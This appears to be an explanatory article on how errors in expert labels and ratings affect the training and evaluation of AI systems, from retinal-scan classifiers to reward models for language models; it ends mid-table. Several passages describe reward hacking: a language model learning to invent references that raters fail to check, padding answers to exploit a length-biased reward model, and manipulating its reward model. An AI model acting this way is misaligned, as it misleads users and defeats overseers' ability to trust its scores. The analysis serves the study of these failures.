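# Training and scoring AI systems against fallible expert judgement

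## Experts as the reference standard, and where the gap from the goal opens

Developers of many artificial intelligence (AI) systems treat the judgements of human experts as correct, both when they train a system and when they score it. For example, doctors grade the scans that a diagnostic program learns from, and programmers pick the better of two pieces of code that a language model has written. But experts disagree with one another, and sometimes they agree and are wrong. A system can therefore match its experts closely and still not do what its designers wanted. The size of this gap depends on the kind of mistakes the experts make and on how hard the training pushes the system towards a high score.

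Programs that diagnose diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina are a good running example. In this condition, diabetes damages the small blood vessels at the back of the eye. Early treatment works, but without it the patient may go permanently blind. According to Google Research's *Deep Learning for Detection of Diabetic Eye Disease*, automating the diagnosis is meant to help find patients in need where specialists who can detect the disease are scarce.

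Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, gathered 128,175 retinal photographs from the United States and India. They paid 54 ophthalmologists and final-year trainees to grade the photographs for retinopathy on a five-step scale (none, mild, moderate, severe, proliferative), with three to seven grades per photograph. They trained a neural network on those grades and tested it on two new sets of photographs, which panels of eight and seven ophthalmologists had graded. A photograph counted as "referable" if at least half the panel judged that it showed moderate or worse retinopathy or signs of swelling in the central retina. On the larger set, at a setting that kept false alarms low, the network flagged 90.3% of the photographs that the panel called referable and passed 98.1% of the others.

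The doctors' grades served both as training labels for the network and as the answer key for measuring its performance. Gulshan and colleagues drew the panels for the key from the most self-consistent graders, and they asked for a further test with a key from experts who had not helped to build the program. Such a test matters because if the same habit of judgement affects both the labels and the key, a network that copies the habit will be scored as correct.

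### The best available test

In medicine, whatever stands in for the truth in such a comparison is called the reference standard. Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues (2016), in *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies*, define it as the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present, and they reserve "gold standard" for one without error. The distinction matters in practice because only an autopsy could confirm some conditions, and doctors need an answer sooner.

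Opinion and practice among doctors, laboratories and regulators determine which method counts as the reference standard, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). A method can be the standard even if everyone knows it is wrong for a fair share of patients. The guidance does require that the reference not take the new test's result into account. A doctor who sees the program's result before grading the photograph may lean towards it, and the program would then score higher because it influenced the doctor.

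Machine learning adopted the idea, often under the name "ground truth", which rather hides the distinction. Montagnon, Cerny and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning workflow in radiology*, describe the reference standard as the knowledge that the model is expected to learn. When people supply it, the developers have to decide how many readers to use, how expert they should be and what to do when they disagree. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, list three common ways to settle disagreements: a majority vote, arbitration by a senior colleague, and adjudication, in which the graders discuss each disputed case until they agree. The same photographs can receive different grades depending on the method.

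Excluding cases also shapes the answer key. *The Clinical Influence after Implementation of Convolutional Neural Network-Based Software* reports a test of a retinal program in which the final analysis covered only photographs that at least two of three ophthalmologists had graded alike. This is a sensible way to get a cleaner key, but it removes the photographs to which all three gave different grades, which are probably among the hardest.

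### Sensitivity, specificity and kappa

Two numbers describe how a yes-or-no test compares with its reference standard. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, give an example with 1,000 people, 200 of whom have a heart disorder:

| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
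|---|---|---|---|
| Disorder present | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Disorder absent | 100 | 700 | 800 |

Sensitivity is 160/200, or 0.80, and specificity is 700/800, or 0.875, so the false-negative rate is 0.20 and the false-positive rate is 0.125. Of the 260 people the test flags, 160 are ill, just over six in ten. That proportion depends on how common the disorder is. If only 20 people in the thousand had it, the same test would flag 16 of them and about 120 healthy people.

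The sensitivity and specificity of a program that outputs a probability depend on the cut-off its developers choose. With a lower cut-off, Gulshan and colleagues' network reached a sensitivity of 97.5% on the larger set, but its specificity fell to 93.4%.

Experts can be scored the same way. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compares an algorithm with the human graders of Thailand's national screening programme, scoring both against the adjudicated grades of an international panel. The algorithm had much higher sensitivity when measured against those grades, though a different panel might have graded differently.

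Often nobody has a better reference at hand, and the only thing to measure is whether two experts agree. Simple percentages flatter them. Suppose that the four numbers in the table came from two doctors, one of whom called 200 people ill and the other 260. They agree on 860 people out of 1,000. But two doctors who handed out those same totals at random would agree in 0.20 × 0.26 + 0.80 × 0.74 = 0.644 of cases. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the doctors fill:

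kappa = (0.860 − 0.644) / (1 − 0.644) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On scales with several steps, weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The earlier studies of retinopathy grading that Krause and colleagues cite found kappas between 0.40 and 0.65.

The correction matters most where nearly everyone is healthy. In Gulshan and colleagues' larger test set, pairs of ophthalmologists agreed about 96% of the time on whether a photograph was referable. On the photographs that the majority called referable, average agreement was 77.7%, and all eight doctors agreed on only about a fifth.

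However, kappa measures only agreement, so two doctors with the same blind spot can reach a kappa of 1. For this reason, the FDA asks manufacturers who lack a proper reference standard to report "agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity, and warns that two tests can agree and both be wrong. The same limitation matters when kappa is used to recruit graders. *Feasibility and patient acceptability of a novel artificial intelligence-based screening model* describes a retinal program whose 21 graders each reached a kappa of at least 0.70 with one experienced ophthalmologist. This requirement keeps out careless graders, but it may also favour graders who share that ophthalmologist's mistakes.

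### How the judgements get into the system

A classifier such as the retinal program is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. The network of Gulshan and colleagues had 22 million. The function turns the brightness of the pixels into a number between 0 and 1, for instance the probability that the retinopathy is moderate or worse. During training, an algorithm goes through all the photographs many times, comparing the output for each with the doctors' grade and shifting each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The procedure's only information about the patient's eye comes from the photograph and the grade, so the network learns to estimate what a grader would say. If 70% of graders would call a certain kind of photograph moderate or worse, then under the usual ways of measuring error the best output is 0.7, whatever the eye's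 actual condition.

Language models need a different method, because an open question has too many acceptable answers to list. Developers show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They use many such comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and in the standard form the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean even odds, a lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two points means an 88% chance. The language model itself is the policy, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. During training, the policy produces answers and the reward model scores them, but people never judge most of these answers. The algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more probable and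 low-scoring ones less probable, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

When answers are easier to check, developers can instead use a verifier, a program or model that marks them right or wrong during training. It may compare a final number with an answer key, run code against a set of tests or check a formal proof step by step. Verifiers still depend on experts, because somebody has to write the key and the tests. If the tests leave out an important case, code that fails on that case can still pass.

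### From the goal to the behaviour

The path from what the designers want to what the system does has five stations, and something can go missing between any two of them:

intended target → measurable target → expert judgement → learned model → behaviour after optimisation

The intended target is what the designers want the system to get right, in this case whether the patient has the eye disease. A proxy is any measurable quantity they use in its place, and a reference standard is one kind of proxy.

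A reference standard can diverge from its goal before any doctor looks at a photograph. Macular oedema is swelling that thickens the central retina, and a single flat photograph does not show thickness well. Gulshan and colleagues therefore used a substitute sign: hard exudates (fatty deposits from leaking vessels) within one disc diameter of the macula. The disc is the spot where the optic nerve enters the eye. A patient who has the swelling without these deposits counts as free of it, even if every grader follows the rule exactly.

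Graders do not always follow the rule exactly. Some of the retina specialists in the study by Krause and colleagues at first counted exudates out to two disc diameters. Graders also overlook signs of the disease. A microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a capillary that is often the earliest sign, is easy to miss.

The next step, fitting the network to the grades, can go wrong even when the grades are right. If one hospital sends mostly severe cases and its camera has a bluish tint, a network can lower its training error by treating the tint as a sign of disease. Gulshan and colleagues used photographs from hundreds of clinics and a range of cameras to reduce this risk, but they still could not say exactly which features their network relied on.

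The last loss comes from selection for a high score. The pressure is modest in the retinal case, where the team tries various settings and keeps those that do best on graded photographs. Even so, a version that repeats the graders' oversights can beat one that catches what they missed. With a language model, the training method itself selects for a high score. If the reward model has learned to associate length with quality, the policy can raise its score by padding its answers. People often cite Goodhart's law here, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

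Drift is the combined effect of these losses, measured as the distance between the intended target and the finished system's behaviour. (Engineers also use the word for a separate problem, changes in the data after a system goes into service.) The losses don't always add up, since an over-strict rule and a lenient grader may partly cancel out. The usual score captures only part of the drift, because comparing the system with the doctors' answer key shows how far it has moved from the doctors, but not how far the doctors, or the rule they were applying, had already moved from the disease. Gulshan and colleagues warn that their program may do worse on subtle findings that most ophthalmologists would not identify; their answer key would count such a miss as correct.

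### Random, systematic and exploitable error

How much harm a mistaken judgement does depends less on how often it occurs than on whether it follows a pattern.

An error is random if, given the truth, its probability does not depend on the case or on the system's answer. For example, a grader might mean to click "mild" but hit "moderate" once in a few hundred photographs, regardless of what the photograph looks like. The error rate may differ between sick and healthy eyes, as long as it is the same for all sick eyes and the same for all healthy ones. If a second and third grader label the same photograph, they will usually outvote the grader who made the mistake.

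Systematic error depends on some feature of the case or of the answer, so a model can learn it. Krause and colleagues found dust spots and lens artefacts that look like microaneurysms. The same speck appears in many photographs, so a grader who takes it for disease will do so repeatedly, and a network trained on those grades can learn the mistake. Adding graders helps only if some of them recognise the speck, and adding photographs does not help. The FDA makes the same point about studies of diagnostic tests, where adding subjects reduces statistical uncertainty but not bias.

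An exploitable error is a systematic error that rewards wrong answers and that the system can learn to trigger. The retinal program has little scope for this because it cannot put dust on the lens, but a language model controls what its judges see. Suppose doctors rate its answers to medical questions and rarely look up the references. They may then rate a wrong answer with an invented reference above a correct answer with none, and the model can learn to invent references for any question. The doctors' failure to check references might have affected only a few answers in an ordinary sample before training, but it could affect most of them afterwards.

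### Whether there is a truth apart from the experts

Calling a judgement an error assumes that something else makes it wrong. This is mostly safe with disease, since whether a retina is swollen doesn't depend on how the panel voted. The validity of a proof likewise doesn't depend on who refereed it. In such cases we can hope to check the experts against something better. Montagnon and colleagues mention tissue samples, follow-up examinations, other kinds of scan, and clinical outcomes such as the time until a tumour returns. These also have weaknesses (a tissue sample may miss part of the lesion, and pathologists also differ in their readings), but their mistakes are not necessarily the same ones a doctor would make when looking at a photograph.

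With style and tone, expert opinion is part of what makes the answer right. No independent test can show whether a letter of condolence is tactful. A judge can still make a mistake by rushing or misreading the letter, but it is a mistake because it differs from what that judge, or the letter's intended readers, would think on reflection. When two doctors disagree about whether a retina is swollen, at least one of them is wrong, but two editors who disagree about a sentence may both be right about their own readers. A majority vote would then discard a correct judgement.

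Many questions put to experts are partly about fact and partly about convention, and retinal grading is an example. The presence of a haemorrhage is a fact about the eye, but whether an eye with numerous haemorrhages is "moderate" or "severe" is partly a convention, and Krause and colleagues found grey areas that the official definitions did not settle. The three specialists resolved many of their initial disagreements by working out more precise definitions, so to some extent they drew the boundary themselves. Comparisons between a language model's answers mix fact and convention more thoroughly. A doctor who prefers one reply about a drug over another may be responding to the dose it gives or to its tone, and the reward model is trained on a single verdict that covers both.

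## What wrong labels do to a fitted model and to its score

A network trained on doctors' grades learns to estimate the grade a doctor would give. If we know how often the doctors are wrong, and in which direction, we can calculate what the network will predict. We can also calculate how a network will score when it is tested against grades that contain such errors.

### What a well-fitted model predicts

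Take a yes-or-no label, such as whether a retinal photograph shows referable disease, and suppose at first that the graders' errors are random. Let p(x) be the true probability of disease in an eye whose photograph looks like x. It can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because a photograph is not always enough to tell whether the eye has the disease. Let a be the graders' false-positive rate and b their false-negative rate.

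A grader can call the photograph diseased in two ways. Either the eye has the disease and the grader sees it, which has probability (1 − b) p(x), or the eye is healthy and the grader raises a false alarm, which has probability a (1 − p(x)). Adding the two gives the probability of the label "diseased":

p′(x) = (1 − b) p(x) + a (1 − p(x)) = a + (1 − a − b) p(x)

A flexible model trained on enough photographs will learn to predict p′(x), the probability of the expert's label, instead of p(x). In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove a more general form of the formula, in which a and b may vary between photographs.

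Suppose the graders flag 1% of healthy eyes by mistake (a = 0.01) and miss 25% of diseased ones (b = 0.25). The model's output then runs from 0.01 for an eye that is certainly healthy to 0.75 for one that is certainly diseased. Mislabelling multiplies any difference in true probability by 1 − a − b, which is 0.74 here. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) uses the absolute value of this factor to measure how badly the labels are damaged, from 1 for intact labels to 0 for labels that contain no information about the disease.

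If a + b is greater than 1, the factor is negative and the labels are informative but reversed. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, tested a ten-class version of this by training a small network on handwritten digits after replacing every label with a wrong digit. The network classified only 0.5% of new images correctly, when guessing would have given about 10%, yet its outputs still held information about the true digit, because a label that is always wrong rules out one digit.

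As long as a + b stays below 1, a higher true probability always means a higher output, so the model ranks patients in the right order. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which deals with the same problem in separating gamma rays from other particles, notes that a good scoring function can be learned directly from the noisy labels and that the only difficulty is where to put the decision threshold. Given enough data, a clinic that fills its appointments from the highest risk down would therefore see the same patients as it would if the labels had no random errors.

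Most systems do use a threshold, though. Suppose the model flags a patient when its output exceeds 0.5. Rearranging the formula, it flags those for whom

p(x) > (0.5 − a) / (1 − a − b)

If both error rates equal e, the right-hand side is (0.5 − e)/(1 − 2e), which is 0.5. Equal random errors therefore pull all the outputs towards one half without moving any from one side to the other. Unequal errors can move an output across one half and change the model's decision. With a = 0.01 and b = 0.25, the right-hand side is 0.49/0.74, or 0.66, so the model flags an eye only if its true probability of disease exceeds 66%. An eye with a 60% chance of disease gets an output of 0.45, and the program classifies it as healthy.

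Even when both error rates equal e, 50% is the only cut-off that wrong labels don't shift. Menon and colleagues show that a true probability above t corresponds to an output above t + e(1 − 2t), which equals t only when t is one half. In screening, missing a disease usually does more harm than an unnecessary appointment, so clinics choose lower cut-offs. Suppose a clinic wants to refer everyone with more than a 10% chance of disease, and its graders err 10% of the time in each direction. The correct cut-off on the model's output is 0.18. If the clinic uses 0.10, it will refer every patient whose true probability is above zero, which is nearly everyone. A developer who knows the error rates a and b can invert the formula to correct the outputs, but those rates are hard to estimate.

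### The cost of random error in labels

All of this assumes plenty of data. When labels are limited, random errors also slow learning, and the number of labels needed rises steeply as the error rate approaches one half.

In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) analyze a learner that has to choose from a finite list of rules, one of which is right. When every label is correct, the learner can discard any rule that conflicts with even one example. With 1,000 rules, about 108 examples are enough for it to be 98% sure of choosing one that is wrong on at most a tenth of cases. But a single wrong label can eliminate the right rule, so the learner has to pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels instead.

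Suppose each label is wrong with probability e, independently of everything else. The right rule then disagrees with a fraction e of the labels. A rule that is wrong on a fraction d of cases disagrees with the label either when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or when the rule is right and the label is wrong:

d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e = e + d(1 − 2e)

Label errors shrink the measured difference between the right rule and the wrong one from d to d(1 − 2e). Chance fluctuations in a measured rate shrink only with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many labels. The number of labels needed therefore grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)².

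| Labels wrong at random (e) | What is left of a 10-point difference | Multiple of labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 points | 1.6 |
| 20% | 6 points | 2.8 |
| 30% | 4 points | 6.3 |
| 40% | 2 points | 25 |
| 45% | 1 point | 100 |

These multiples come from an upper bound on the number of labels needed, so a learner might need fewer. The general lower bound of van Rooyen and Williamson implies a factor of only 1/(1 − a − b), which is 1.7 at 20% error and 5 at 40%. They say they do not know which bound is loose in general, although the two bounds match in some cases.

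The squared factor was intended to guide purchasing decisions, and it is useful for them. Labels with 20% random error are worth less than half as much as labels with 5% error, since (0.9/0.6)² = 2.25. A developer should be willing to pay a careful grader up to about twice as much per photograph as a careless one. But this holds only if the careless grader's errors are random.

### Memorised labels and early stopping

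The formula for p′(x) describes a model that has averaged the grades of many similar photographs, but a large network doesn't have to average them. The retinal network of Gulshan and colleagues had far more parameters than training photographs, and such a network may be able to fit each photograph's label separately, including the wrong ones. It can then assign too extreme a probability to a mislabelled photograph, and may do the same for new photographs that resemble it.

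Baygorrea and Gomes tracked this during training, again with handwritten digits but now with only some of the labels replaced. Earlier work they cite found that networks often learn the general pattern first and fit the wrong labels later. As their network memorised more of the wrong labels, its outputs held more information about which wrong label each training image had been given. They also drew new wrong labels for images the network had not trained on, and found that its outputs held almost no information about them. This is expected, because random errors have no pattern that could carry over to new images.

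The usual remedy is early stopping, which *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) describes as halting training before the error on new cases starts to rise. Developers generally decide when to stop by testing the network on examples kept out of training. Early stopping relies on the network learning the correct labels first. It may do so because correct labels on similar photographs all push the parameters the same way, while random mistakes push in various directions and largely cancel. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves that a simple two-layer network first fits all the correctly labelled examples but not the mislabelled ones. Once the network has little left to learn from the correctly labelled examples, the mislabelled ones dominate the updates, and it fits them using irrelevant details of each image.

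However, networks do not always learn the correct labels first. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, with some of the answers replaced at random. At the start of training, the networks memorised the wrong answers slightly faster than the right ones, and the same happened with handwritten digits. This may be because Liu and Lu calculated each update from the whole training set at once, which can give a wrong label more influence than a correct one. Even so, above a certain size, larger networks did better on new sums. With 80% of the training answers wrong, Liu and Lu could still get nearly perfect accuracy from a trained network by keeping only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, so the network had learned the rule of addition even though the memorised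 wrong answers obscured it.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, found that whether early stopping helps depends on the network. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,600 correctly labelled pictures, and added 1,400 pictures of cars, each labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Small and shallow networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorised the cars. Large, deep networks did not, and performed best after they had fitted all the random labels. The results were similar when the randomly labelled pictures were also of cats and dogs. In a simpler mathematical model, they showed that either outcome is possible, depending on the balance between the part of the model that learns the common rule and the part that can store exceptions. They leave open how a deep network arrives at a good balance.

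So early stopping is a reasonable precaution for a small network and may be unnecessary for a large one, at least when the label errors are random, as they were in these experiments. Developers usually decide when to stop by checking the network against held-out labels from the same experts. If a fraction e of those labels are wrong, at random and equally often in both directions, a network with true accuracy A agrees with a fraction e + (1 − 2e)A of them, which peaks at the same time as A. Systematic errors, however, also appear in the held-out labels, so agreement may peak when the network reproduces those errors most closely.

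### Errors that depend on the case

Systematic errors have rates that vary with what the photograph shows, so a and b in the formula become a(x) and b(x). Menon and colleagues prove that if the two rates are equal for every photograph and always below one half, the best yes-or-no classifier is the same as with perfect labels, however much the rates vary between photographs. Under these conditions, a flexible model with enough data will still learn the correct boundary between yes and no, even if graders are nearly always right about clear cases and only a little better than a coin toss on hard ones.

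They tested a case like this with handwritten sixes and sevens. They removed the images closest to the boundary between the two digits, then flipped some of the remaining labels, more often for images nearer the boundary. An ordinary linear model got 98.7% of new images right with about 16% of the labels flipped, 94.5% with about 30% flipped, and 68.7% with 45% flipped. An algorithm designed for this pattern of errors got 80.9% right in the last case.

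But the model may no longer rank cases correctly. Suppose one photograph has a true probability of 0.9 but is so blurred that graders err 40% of the time, whichever label is correct, and another has a true probability of 0.7 and graders err only 5% of the time. The model outputs 0.58 for the first and 0.68 for the second, so a clinic working down the list would see the patients in the wrong order. Menon and colleagues show that the order stays correct if, roughly, errors are most common where the true probability is near 0.5 and become rarer towards 0 and 1.

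Wrong labels do the most damage when experts are wrong more often than right about some recognisable kind of case. Suppose graders catch most lesions but miss 70% of the subtle ones. For a photograph that certainly shows a subtle lesion, p(x) = 1 and b(x) = 0.7, so p′(x) = 0.3. The best-fitting model outputs 0.3 and classifies the eye as healthy. It may distinguish such photographs perfectly well and have correctly learned that graders usually label them healthy.

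More data makes this worse. With ten photographs of subtle lesions in the training set, there is about a 5% chance that the graders catch most of them, in which case the model might learn the right answer by luck. With a hundred, the chance is below one in 10,000. As the training set grows, the model's estimate converges on 0.3. Nobody can detect the problem from the labels alone, because they would look the same if the graders never erred and only 30% of such eyes were diseased.

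Angluin and Laird give a minimal example of how a wrong rule can agree with the labels more often than the right one. There are two kinds of case, and both are truly positive. The rarer kind makes up 10% of cases and gets the wrong label 60% of the time, while the common kind gets the wrong label 48% of the time. The right rule, which calls everything positive, disagrees with 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 49.2% of the labels. A rule that calls only the rare kind negative disagrees with 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 47.2%. A learner that minimises disagreement will therefore choose the wrong rule, even though more than half the labels are right. The experts' error rate has to be below one half for each kind of case that the model can tell apart, not just on average.

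### Noisy preferences between answers

The same algebra applies to comparisons between two answers from a language model. Under the standard formula, a lead of two points in the reward model's score means that people prefer the better answer 88% of the time. Suppose that raters click the wrong button on a random fifth of the comparisons. The better answer then wins 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.88 = 73% of the time, which is what a lead of one point would produce without the errors. Larger leads shrink more, because no answer can win more than 80% of its comparisons, which corresponds to a lead of about 1.4 points. The reward model can still put the answers in the right order, but it will underestimate the gap between a good answer and a terrible one.

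*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) studies methods that adjust the language model directly, without a separate reward model, to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Im and Li analyze a simplified task with two possible one-word answers. The model represents each question internally as a long list of numbers, and questions with the same correct answer form a cluster. Im and Li flip each preference with probability e and ask how often the trained model prefers the wrong answer when given a new question.

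If the clusters are compact and far enough apart, and there are enough comparisons, the error stays near zero until e comes close to 50%. How close e can get before the guarantee fails depends on the number of comparisons. The gap shrinks roughly with the square root of that number, so going from 1,000 comparisons to 100,000 cuts it to about an eighth. When the clusters overlap more, the model needs many more comparisons to tolerate the same e. Im and Li get nearly the same result for raters who are unsure, and so err more often, when the two answers are close in quality. In their experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, the way performance fell off also depended on how the data was distributed.

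This result is encouraging about careless raters, but it depends on a short training run and on clusters with a particular mathematical shape, though Im and Li checked that Llama's internal representations roughly match that shape. It also assumes that the better answer wins more often than it loses. Suppose instead that 60% of doctors prefer a wrong answer with an invented reference to a correct answer without one. A reward model fitted to their choices scores the wrong answer about 0.4 points higher, and collecting more comparisons makes the estimate of that lead more precise but doesn't remove it.

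### A perfect model scored by an imperfect expert

Experts' mistakes affect the score as well as the model. Consider 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. An expert finds 75 of the ill patients and raises 9 false alarms:

| | Expert says ill | Expert says healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually ill | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Actually healthy | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 84 | 916 | 1,000 |

The expert, whose true sensitivity is 75% and true specificity 99%, sees 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill, and calls 84 ill and 916 healthy. If we score a model that is always right against these verdicts, it flags 75 of the 84 patients the expert called ill, so its measured sensitivity is 89.3%. It clears 891 of the 916 the expert called healthy, so its measured specificity is 97.3%. The other 25 are ill patients whom the expert missed, and they count as the model's false alarms. The model and the expert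 agree on 966 patients, or 96.6%.

A model that copies the expert exactly gets 100% on all three measures, although it misses a quarter of the ill patients. The copy also scores higher on kappa, with 1 against about 0.80 for the perfect model.

Even the number of ill patients is wrong, at 84 instead of 100. For this reason, Botella, Huang and Suero distinguish observed from true prevalence in *Multinomial tree models for assessing the status of the reference* (2013). With an imperfect reference, each cell of the usual two-by-two table contains some patients who belong in another, so both sensitivity and specificity are biased.

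The bias can be much larger when the disease is rare, as it can be in a screening programme. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 patients were ill, and the expert had the same error rates. On average, the expert would find 7.5 of them and raise false alarms for 9.9 of the 990 healthy patients, or 1%. The perfect model would then have a measured sensitivity of 7.5/17.4, or 43%, because most of the patients whom the expert called ill would be healthy. Its overall agreement with the expert would still be 98.8%.

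### The ceiling of an answer key

Wrong labels also limit the test score of a model that answers every question correctly. Suppose an exam for language models has yes-or-no questions, and 10% of the answers in its key are wrong. A model that gets every question right scores 90%. To score 95%, a model has to give the key's wrong answer on at least 5% of the questions, because the correctly keyed questions make up only 90% of the exam.

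We can also relate a model's score, S, to its true accuracy. Let m be the percentage of questions on which the model matches a wrong key. The model is correct on the S − m percent of questions where it matches a correct key, and on the 10 − m percent where the key is wrong and it does not match. Its true accuracy is therefore S + 10 − 2m.

| Score against the key | Wrong keys matched (m) | True accuracy |
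|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 to 10% of questions | 80% to 100% |
| 95% | 5% to 10% of questions | 85% to 95% |
| 100% | 10% of questions | 90% |

A score of 90% is compatible with a perfect model and with one that gets a fifth of the questions wrong. A developer who sees the score rise from 90% to 95% cannot tell whether the model has improved. (With more than two options per question the lower ends of these ranges can drop further, since a model can miss the wrong key and still be wrong.)

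If the wrong keys are random slips, a capable model cannot predict them unless it saw the key during training. A score well above the ceiling therefore suggests that the questions have leaked, that the model shares the misconceptions of whoever wrote the key, or that the 10% error estimate was too high.

Disagreement between experts suggests another ceiling on a model's score, and developers often compare the model's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. *Discrepancy Ratio*, by Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues, proposes a measure that compares a model's predictions with the experts' labels while allowing for how much the experts disagree among themselves. On two medical imaging tasks, the paper's models scored better than the best human experts in the data. That doesn't necessarily mean the models were more accurate. Suppose that each doctor's measurement of a lesion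 varies around the panel's average with a mean squared deviation of 1. The mean squared difference between two doctors is then 2, while a model that always predicts the panel's average has a mean squared difference of only 1 from each doctor. The model agrees with the doctors better than they agree with each other, even if the whole panel measures every lesion too large.

### Shared and independent errors

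Most models fall between the perfect model and the exact copy of the expert. They make mistakes of their own, and their scores depend on whether those mistakes are on the same patients as the expert's.

A second model could have exactly the expert's error rates but make its errors independently of the expert's. Among the same 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill, it would flag 75% of the ill patients and 1% of the healthy ones, whatever the expert said about them. The expert called 84 patients ill, of whom 75 really are. On average, the model would flag 56.25 of those 75 and 0.09 of the expert's 9 false alarms. Its measured sensitivity would therefore be 56.34/84, or 67.1%, which is lower than its true sensitivity of 75%.

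| | True sensitivity | Measured sensitivity | True specificity | Measured specificity | True accuracy | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 100% | 89.3% | 100% | 97.3% | 100% | 96.6% |
| Independent errors | 75% | 67.1% | 99% | 97.0% | 96.6% | 94.5% |
| Copy of the expert | 75% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 96.6% | 100% |

The last two models are equally good at finding the disease, but their measured sensitivities are 33 points apart. Independent errors made the score too low because each of the expert's mistakes was likely to count against the model, while shared errors made it too high because the model's mistakes were counted as correct when they matched the expert's.

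When errors in the reference are independent and equally common in both directions, the better model still scores higher, though by a smaller margin. With a 10% error rate in the reference, models with true accuracies of 95% and 90% score 86% and 82%. Errors that a model shares with the reference can reverse the order, as they do here between the copy and the perfect model.

Full independence is probably rare. Botella and colleagues assume it in their statistical model but call the assumption debatable. The same blur in a photograph can lead both a model and an expert to the wrong answer, even if neither has learned from the other. Suppose that half of the 100 ill patients are easy cases that both the model and the expert always catch, and the other half are hard cases that each catches half the time, independently. Both still have a true sensitivity of 75%, but on average they now both catch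 62.5 of the ill patients instead of 56.25. The model's measured sensitivity rises from 67.1% to 74.5%. This is close to the true figure only because, in this example, the increase from shared errors happens to offset nearly all of the decrease from wrong labels.

Training a model on labels from the same experts who provide the scoring verdicts makes it more likely to share their errors, because it learns their habits directly. Scoring against those verdicts can also penalise improvement. Suppose a developer starts with a model that exactly copies an expert's verdicts, then finds a version that catches 10 of the 25 ill patients the expert missed, with no other change. True sensitivity rises from 75% to 85%. Measured against the expert's verdicts, sensitivity stays at 100%, specificity falls from 100% to 98.9%, and agreement falls from 100% to 99%. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring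 version will discard the better one.

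## Optimising a system against a learned copy of expert judgement

A reward model may match the experts' judgements on nearly all ordinary answers. But the answers it overrates are more likely than others to get the highest scores, so an algorithm that searches for high scores will tend to find those answers.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) attributes the familiar wording about measures and targets to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

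Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways that optimising against an imperfect measure can fail, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, apply these categories to reward models. The mildest is selection on noise, or "regressional" Goodhart. The top-scoring answer usually owes its score partly to quality and partly to errors in its favour, so it is usually worse than its score suggests, though still better than average.

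"Extremal" Goodhart happens when training pushes a system outside the range in which proxy and goal agree. Suppose that, among the answers raters compared, longer ones were always better. The reward model learns to favour length, and the policy then writes answers longer than any the raters saw. At those lengths more text no longer helps, and an answer with a higher score can be worse.

The list also includes a "causal" variant, in which a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. For example, a policy can lengthen its answers with padding that does not improve them. In the "adversarial" variant, the policy manipulates the reward model, though Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this.

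### The best of a thousand answers

In a simple case, we can calculate how much quality a developer loses by selecting answers partly on noise. Suppose the true quality of a model's answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The developer generates 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

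Quality and error each have a variance of 1, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the winning score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Because the two variances are equal, quality accounts for half of the winning score on average, or about 2.3. If the developer could have chosen by true quality, the winner's quality would have averaged 3.24.

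In general, the share of the score that reflects true quality is Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)). If quality and error are normal and independent, this share stays the same however many answers the developer chooses from. With a million answers, the winner scores about 6.9 and has a true quality of 3.4. More selection widens the gap between score and true quality, but it never does harm, because true quality rises too.

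That conclusion depends on large errors being extremely rare. Suppose instead that one answer in 1,000 also contains something that causes the reward model to wrongly add between 10 and 1,000 points to the score, regardless of the answer's quality.

| Answers to choose from | Winning score, normal error | True value, normal error | True value, with rare large errors added |
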